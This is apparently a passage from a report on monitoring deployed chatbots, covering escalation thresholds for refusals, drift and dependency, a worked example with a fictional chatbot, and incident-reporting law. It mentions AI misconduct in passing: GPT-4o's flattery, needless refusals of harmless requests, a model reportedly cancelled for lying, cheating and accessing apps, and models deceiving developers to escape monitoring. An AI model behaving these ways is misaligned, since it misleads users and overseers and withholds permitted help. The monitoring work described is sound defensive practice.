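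Bevan and Hood's compromise is to make monitoring transparent "in process and in retrospect but not in real time." They compare it to speed cameras: drivers may know where the cameras are but not which ones are switched on. Before a release, a company could publish its metrics, definitions, baselines, largest acceptable worsening and required responses. It would withhold the test items, the choice of conversations for audit, the judge's exact instructions and the number of complaints that triggers a review. After some months, it could publish the complaint threshold, retired test items and a record of alarms and its responses to them.

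Independent auditors can check the private part in the meantime, provided they see the failed attempts and the log of definition changes as well as the final scores. They also need a reason to look for problems. In the Soviet system, the bodies that supervised factories shared the factories' interest in the success indicators, so they tolerated or even encouraged gaming. Bevan and Hood also found an "audit hole" in the English health service, where checks on the data were occasional and partial. In 2002, auditors spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. An auditor whom the company chooses, pays and can replace after a bad report may have little reason to look for such problems. A regulator or an outside body should therefore appoint the auditor, who should be free to publish its conclusions without the company's approval.

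## A complete escalation rule for drift, dependency and refusal rate

An auditor can check whether a company followed its escalation rule only if the company has written down the whole rule. Control charts, drug-safety screening and clinical alert design address different questions, so each can supply part of the rule.

| | Control charts | Drug-safety screening | Clinical alert design |
|---|---|---|---|
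| Question answered | Has this metric left its usual range? | Is one kind of complaint unusually common for this product? | Is this alarm reliable enough to justify the response? |
| Data needed | At least 20 to 25 past values from a stable period | User reports sorted by product and complaint, with user counts if available | The alarm's error rates, the frequency of real trouble and the cost of each response |
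| What sets the cut-off | The acceptable number of false alarms | Performance on known reactions, and reviewers' capacity | The cost of a missed harm relative to a needless response |
| Typical failure | A harmful but steady level raises no alarm | Publicity, duplicates or a fault shared by all products distorts the comparison | Staff stop responding to frequent alerts |
| Best-suited metric | Refusal rates, and drift on fixed prompts | Dependency complaints and rare, severe harms | Any metric that can lead to a mitigation or rollback |

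Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend choosing a monitoring method by the costs of false alarms and late detection, and strengthening the response as the risk becomes more severe. A company can do both by using charts and user reports to decide when to investigate, and comparing costs to decide when to go further.

### Four levels of response

Suppose a company runs Alder, a fictional chatbot with 40 million weekly users. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and a real company would have to derive its own from its data.

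| Level | Response | Deadline | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Note the movement and check the log of recent changes | Next working day | Analyst on duty |
| Investigate | Check the judge, the traffic and recent changes; pause any rollout in progress | First written finding within 24 hours, unless the metric has its own deadline | Safety engineer on call |
| Mitigate | Change the system prompt, restrict a feature or hold a rollout at its current share | Within 24 hours of confirming the problem | Head of safety |
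| Roll back | Return users to the last approved version or configuration | Decision within 4 hours, completion within 24 | Incident lead |

Other designs also grade their responses. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), which covers models that deteriorate when trained on AI-generated data, uses a traffic-light scale in which amber triggers a guarded mode and red triggers a rollback plan. *Assured autonomy* (2025) escalates its response as problems persist. One breach of a hard limit narrows what the system may do, persistent breaches return it to a conservative policy, and if a high-risk state is sustained, the system needs human approval before it acts.

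*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) recommends that companies set triggers in advance, name who may decide, and plan for times when senior people are unavailable. To cover such absences, Alder's rule is that the response goes ahead by default if a deadline passes without a decision.

The incident lead works outside the product team and can consult the head of product, who has no veto. After a rollback, the company keeps the withdrawn version for testing, because engineers may never find out what went wrong without it. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) calls this "soft demotion" and distinguishes it from removing a component.

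### Thresholds for refusals and drift

Alder has one series for harmless requests and one for harmful requests, and a rise in either is bad. Both use the CUSUM chart described earlier, with an allowance of 0.5 standard deviations.

| | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | Share of 10,000 live requests a day that get no useful answer | Share of 2,000 fixed requests that the model answers | Share of 2,000 fixed ordinary prompts whose labels differ from the approved version's |
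| Baseline | 4.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points | 5.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points | 3.0%, from running the approved version twice |
| Watch | CUSUM above 4 | CUSUM above 4 | One run above 4.2% |
| Investigate | CUSUM above 5 | CUSUM above 5 | Two runs above 4.2% on one day |
| Mitigate | Confirmed rise of more than 0.5 points | Confirmed rise of more than 0.5 points | Only if a harm-linked metric also raises an alarm |
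| Roll back | Confirmed rise of more than 1.5 points, or a mitigation that fails within 48 hours | Confirmed rise of more than 1.5 points, or a mitigation that fails within 48 hours | Never on drift alone |
| First finding due | 24 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Who closes the investigation | Safety engineer on call | Safety engineer on call | Head of evaluations |

The CUSUM already requires persistence, since it usually takes several high days to reach 5. To confirm a rise, the engineer takes a larger sample and checks that the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval is above the limit. For harmless requests, the sample is 40,000 requests from the same day, which the engineer also replays through the approved version to rule out a change in traffic. For harmful requests, the engineer runs the fixed set ten times on both versions. A mitigation succeeds if the upper end of the interval falls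 below 0.5 points.

The drift threshold is about three standard deviations above the 3.0% that an unchanged model produces. The labels cover content such as flattery as well as the type of outcome, because labels for type alone would have missed GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. A judge from a different developer assigns the labels, so that an error in the refusal judge doesn't also move the drift metric. The company runs both fixed sets at Alder's busiest hour, when any compute-saving shortcuts are most likely to be active.

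Drift alone leads only to an investigation because an improvement also counts as drift. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its proposal for when companies should disclose changes to a deployed model. A significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test would require a full re-evaluation, while general behavioral drift would require only updated documentation. It also recommends that companies log every change to system prompts, safety filters, routing and similar components. Alder's company keeps such a log, and investigators read it first.

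### Thresholds for dependency

No single source of evidence on dependency is both fast and reliable, so Alder's rule uses three.

| | Rollout comparison | Monthly trend | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | Difference in the share of users flagged, with 500,000 users on each model | Share flagged among 500,000 random users | Proportional reporting ratio for dependency complaints |
| Baseline | Old model in the same weeks | 0.22%, from the last approved release | Complaints about earlier versions |
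| Investigate | Whole interval above zero | Above 0.24% | At least 3 complaints, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared of at least 4 |
| Mitigate | Upper end still above 0.024 points when the sample is complete | Above 0.24% for two months, with human reviewers confirming the rise | Reviewers find a plausible link to the model in several cases |
| Roll back | Whole interval above 0.024 points | Never on the trend alone | Never on the count alone |
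| Persistence | Limits allow for weekly looks | Two months | Reviewers remove duplicates first |
| First finding due | 24 hours | One week | One week |
| Who closes the investigation | Safety engineer on call | Head of well-being research | Head of well-being research |

The margin of 0.024 points applies to the share of users the judge flags. The judge from earlier examples catches 80% of attached users, so the margin corresponds to a true rise of 0.03 points, or 12,000 of Alder's users. The company has to be able to defend that number to people who don't know what a non-inferiority margin is.

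Only the rollout comparison can lead to a rollback by itself, because it alone assigns users to models at random. The other two are still necessary, since a rollout may end before dependency develops, and users may complain about something the judge doesn't look for.

### Overrides for grave events and expert concern

A threshold on a count takes no account of how bad each event is. Pan and colleagues express risk as

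$$R \approx P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

and note that with AI agents most failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. Alder's charts track something close to the first factor. One death can matter more than thousands of needless refusals, and no chart of daily rates would register it.

Alder's rule therefore lets a single credible report bypass the charts. This applies to reports that a user has died, attempted suicide or stopped essential medication after talking to Alder, or that Alder has given someone usable help with a weapon. Staff have one hour to begin investigating and to arrange help for anyone still in danger. If they can reproduce the behavior, the head of safety orders a mitigation whatever the metrics show. If the mitigation doesn't contain the problem within 24 hours, the company rolls back.

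The other override lets experts act on a concern when the metrics look good. O'Brien and colleagues describe the Andon cord, which any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line, and a similar system at Amazon that lets customer support staff withdraw a product. At Alder, any safety tester can open an investigation by describing a concern in writing. If two testers independently describe the same concern, the rollout stops for up to five working days while the company builds a test for it. The head of safety then decides whether to continue the rollout and records why.

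Under this rule, the vague unease some of OpenAI's testers felt about the GPT-4o update would have been enough to start an investigation, though it might not have stopped the rollout. An investigator who asked them for examples might have found what the examples had in common. The five-day limit is a compromise until Alder's company knows how often its testers' concerns prove justified. The company records the outcome of each concern to find out.

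Staff can also do less than the rule requires if they give a written reason and the incident lead approves. The exception expires after 48 hours unless the incident lead renews it.

### A real regression

On a Monday, Alder's engineers switch on a new router that sends some conversations to a smaller model at busy times. Both models have passed their safety tests, so the engineers skip the staged rollout. They don't know that the smaller model is easier to talk into answering harmful requests when it runs with Alder's system prompt.

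| Day | Harmful requests answered | CUSUM | Drift | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5.6% | 1.00 | 3.9% | None |
| Tuesday | 5.9% | 2.75 | 4.4%, then 4.5% | Investigate (drift) |
| Wednesday | 5.8% | 4.25 | 4.3% | Watch (refusals) |
| Thursday | 6.0% | 6.25 | 4.6% | Investigate, then mitigate |
| Friday | 5.6% | 7.25 | 4.5% | Mitigation in place |
| Saturday | 5.7% | 8.50 | 4.4% | Roll back |
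| Sunday | 5.0% | 2.00 | 3.1% | None |

On Tuesday, the drift alarm triggers an investigation. By Wednesday, the engineer on call has found the router in the change log but has no evidence that it does harm. The share of harmful requests answered never goes above 6.2%, so an ordinary three-sigma chart would not have raised an alarm that week.

The CUSUM passes 5 on Thursday. The engineer reruns the judge on its anchor set of human-labeled cases and finds no change. She then runs the harmful requests through each router ten times and gets 5.0% for the old one and 5.9% for the new one. The lower end of the interval for the rise is 0.61 points, which is enough for a mitigation but not for an immediate rollback. That evening the head of safety adds an instruction to the smaller model's system prompt.

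The instruction helps, but not enough. Ten more runs on Friday give 5.6%, and the upper end of the interval for the remaining rise is 0.89 points. Further runs on Saturday give the same result. When the 48 hours end that evening, the incident lead restores the old router, which takes less than an hour. The CUSUM restarts with a head start of 2.5 in case the repair has failed, and on Sunday it falls to 2.00.

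The review finds that the rule delayed the router's rollback too long. If Alder receives 200,000 harmful requests a day and the fixed set represents them well, the mitigated router still produced about 1,200 extra harmful answers a day, or 2,400 over the two days of waiting. That wait makes sense before withdrawing a model that people have grown used to, but little sense for a router that users can't see and engineers can restore in an hour. By the comparison of harms used in clinical medicine, a rollback with so little downside needs much weaker evidence. The company now requires engineers to restore the old configuration as soon as a problem reaches the mitigate level, if this is quick and removes nothing users value.

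### A false alarm from a judge update

A month later, the provider of the refusal judge updates it without changing its name. The new version now labels many replies with long warnings as not useful.

| Day | Harmless requests without a useful answer | CUSUM | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 4.0% | 0.00 | 3.0% |
| Tuesday | 4.5% | 2.00 | 3.1% |
| Wednesday | 4.4% | 3.50 | 2.9% |
| Thursday | 4.5% | 5.50 | 3.0% |

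The alarm comes on Thursday. The steady drift metric, which uses a different judge, suggests that the model hasn't changed. The engineer then reruns the refusal judge on its anchor set, which includes 500 borderline replies that people had labeled as useful. The judge wrongly rejected 20 of them at the last check and now rejects 56. The engineer also has the judge relabel Monday's sample. It measured 4.0% on Monday and now measures 4.5%. Because the replies are the same, neither the model nor the traffic can explain the difference.

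On Friday the engineer closes the investigation as a false alarm, and nothing about Alder changes. If the rule had required a mitigation as soon as the CUSUM passed 5, the company would have told Alder to refuse less although nothing was wrong with it, and Alder might have started answering more harmful requests.

The company still needs a new baseline, so it relabels the previous 25 days of samples, or 250,000 replies, and gets an average of 4.5%. Relabeling also shows whether a real regression began in the same week. If this week's values had been well above the relabeled baseline, the judge would have explained only part of the rise. Someone outside the product team approves the new baseline because an alarm was open when it changed.

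The investigation took one engineer about a day. The company could have avoided it by running the anchor set every morning, which takes a few hundred calls to the judge. The company adds this daily run to the rule.

### The written record

*Assured autonomy* recommends logging every escalation with the system state, trigger, action and rationale. A defensible rule also needs a recorded reason for each threshold. Alder's entry for the harmful-request series might read as follows.

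| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Metric and baseline | Share of 2,000 fixed harmful requests answered; 5.0% for the version approved on March 2 |
| Reasons for the limits | A rise of 0.5 points means about 1,000 extra harmful answers a day, and a rise of 1.5 points about 3,000. The head of safety judged that the lower figure justifies changing the product and the higher one withdrawing it. |
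| Expected false alarms | 0.8 investigations a year from this chart |
| Validation on past incidents | Detected 5 of 6 (95% interval from 36% to nearly 100%) |
| Validation on injected faults | Detected 80 of 100 faults that raised the metric by 0.8 points |
| Link to harm | Experts judged that 31 of 100 sampled answers would have helped someone do harm |
| Known weaknesses | The requests are six months old and miss newer ways of disguising a harmful purpose |
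| Overrides | One, on April 14: two testers reported that the model accepted false claims of being a doctor. Rollout held for three days; fault confirmed and fixed. |
| Review date | September 1, or earlier if the model, the judge or the request set changes |

Some of these entries show weaknesses, and a reviewer should be suspicious of a record that shows none. The interval for past incidents is so wide that it gives little evidence of how well the rule works. The entry on harm shows that most of the answers the metric counts would not have helped anyone do harm.

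The review date is early because, as Pan and colleagues point out about reliability claims, evidence applies only to the exact configuration that produced it. It expires when the model, the data it retrieves or its tools change. A company that ships a model every month could therefore have to revalidate constantly. A practical compromise is to repeat the injected faults, which can be automated, at each release and the study of harm once or twice a year.

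The record should also give the number of false alarms expected from the whole rule. The two refusal charts should produce about 1.6 a year and drift at most 0.4. With 12 releases a year, rollout comparisons should add about 0.6. If a replay of old complaints suggests another 6 from user reports, the total is about 8.6 a year, or one every six weeks. If four harmful changes occur each year and the rule catches 80% of them, about 27% of investigations will find real harm. That rate is acceptable for an investigation that takes a day. The company can compare the forecast with what happens.

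### What companies publish

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its obligations under California law and the EU's code of practice, including how it handles incidents. OpenAI may learn of possible incidents through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff follow an internal plan to decide whether something is an incident, how severe it is and whom to notify. Response teams then look for the root cause, scope and impact, and may hold a retrospective.

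The framework concerns severe harms, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model, but not emotional dependence or needless refusals. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand, but gives no metric for that monitoring.

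Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the published safety policies of 11 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. About half described a dedicated process for responding to incidents. Microsoft requires its product teams to collect user feedback and deal with problems after release, and xAI describes automatic alerts when a threshold is crossed. The companies' internal practices may be more specific than their published policies.

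OpenAI's framework contains no numerical rollback trigger for refusal rate, drift or dependency, and none appears in Sidhu and colleagues' summaries of the other ten developers' policies. The closest example is a capability threshold. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the coding company Magic promised to activate its safety commitments once a model exceeded 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. That score is easy to check, but it doesn't measure how a deployed model treats its users.

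Companies do act on behavioral results without publishing a trigger. OpenAI, for example, reportedly canceled GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests (report summarized in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). If a company did publish a trigger, outsiders would struggle to check whether it had been followed. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their models and found that eight publish release notes, but only two flag safety-relevant changes in them. Of the seven that also run a chatbot, none discloses which dated version the chatbot is using, so a user couldn't confirm a promised rollback.

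### What the law requires

The most detailed duties are in the safety and security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chapter applies to companies that sign it and whose models pose what EU law calls systemic risk. Signatories commit to defining and justifying measurable risk tiers in advance, and to monitoring their models after release, for example through user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and work with outside researchers. If a risk is not acceptable, they must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary." This is something like a duty to roll back, but each company sets its own criteria, and the duty covers systemic risks rather than everyday behavior.

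Its incident rules could apply to a case of dependency. A signatory must send a first report within a fixed time of learning that its model was involved, or that it probably was:

| Harm | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

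The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and it keeps its records for at least five years. If Alder's company were a signatory, its override for grave events would have to require logging when staff first suspected that the model was involved, because the legal deadline is counted from then. The Code also bars the executive in charge of monitoring risk from running product development, which supports keeping the incident lead outside the product team.

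California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), its main duties for the most advanced developers include publishing safety frameworks, reporting critical safety incidents and protecting whistleblowers. According to Sidhu and colleagues, such incidents cover harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control. They also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Companies have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

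New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

Neither state law would require a report about a jump in refusals or a doubling of emotional attachment. A single suicide after heavy chatbot use would probably fall outside the definition too, but a signatory of the EU Code would have to report the death if the signatory suspected with reasonable likelihood that its model was involved.

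Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 holds developers to their published commitments, which may discourage precision. A company that puts an exact rollback threshold in its framework is easier to catch breaking it than one that promises to respond appropriately. Regulators could reduce that disadvantage by requiring every company to state a threshold and letting each choose the value.

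### Judgment or fixed triggers

OpenAI's framework uses predetermined test results as indicators, but leaves the decision on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold to "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence." There are good reasons for this. A test can be flawed, and Alder's judge update shows how it can produce a precise number that is wrong. Fixed triggers also cover only the failures somebody thought of. O'Brien and colleagues expect such gaps because AI develops quickly and general-purpose models can fail in many ways, so they want staff to be able to act when no threshold has been crossed. Abraham and Bucknall also acknowledge that companies may optimize for whatever test a trigger uses while behavior changes elsewhere.

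These are strong arguments for letting people do more than the rule requires, but much weaker ones for letting them do less. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that criteria fixed in advance prevent a company from adjusting its risk tolerance just before a decision. The decision to launch GPT-4o was also a holistic judgment.

Companies also face more pressure to tolerate a problem as more customers rely on a model. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses depended on either. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that are built into many other products.

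Under Alder's rule, staff can escalate on a written concern, but standing down a response that is due requires the incident lead's approval, and the stand-down expires after two days. O'Brien and colleagues suggest reserving fully automatic action for failures that move too fast for people to respond or that have clearly defined thresholds. None of Alder's aggregate metrics moves that fast, so a person decides at every level, and the automatic default applies only when nobody decides.

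Alder can eventually use the override log to check whether that person's judgment improves on the rule. Suppose its leaders cancel ten rollbacks that the rule required, and three of those releases prove harmful. If the company considers a missed harm nine times as bad as a needless rollback, it should roll back whenever the chance of harm exceeds 10%, so three in ten would suggest that its leaders cancel rollbacks too readily. The evidence would still be weak, because three or more of the ten releases would prove harmful about 7% of the time even if the true rate were only 10%. One company may need many years to collect enough cases, but several companies could do it much sooner by sharing their override logs with a regulator.
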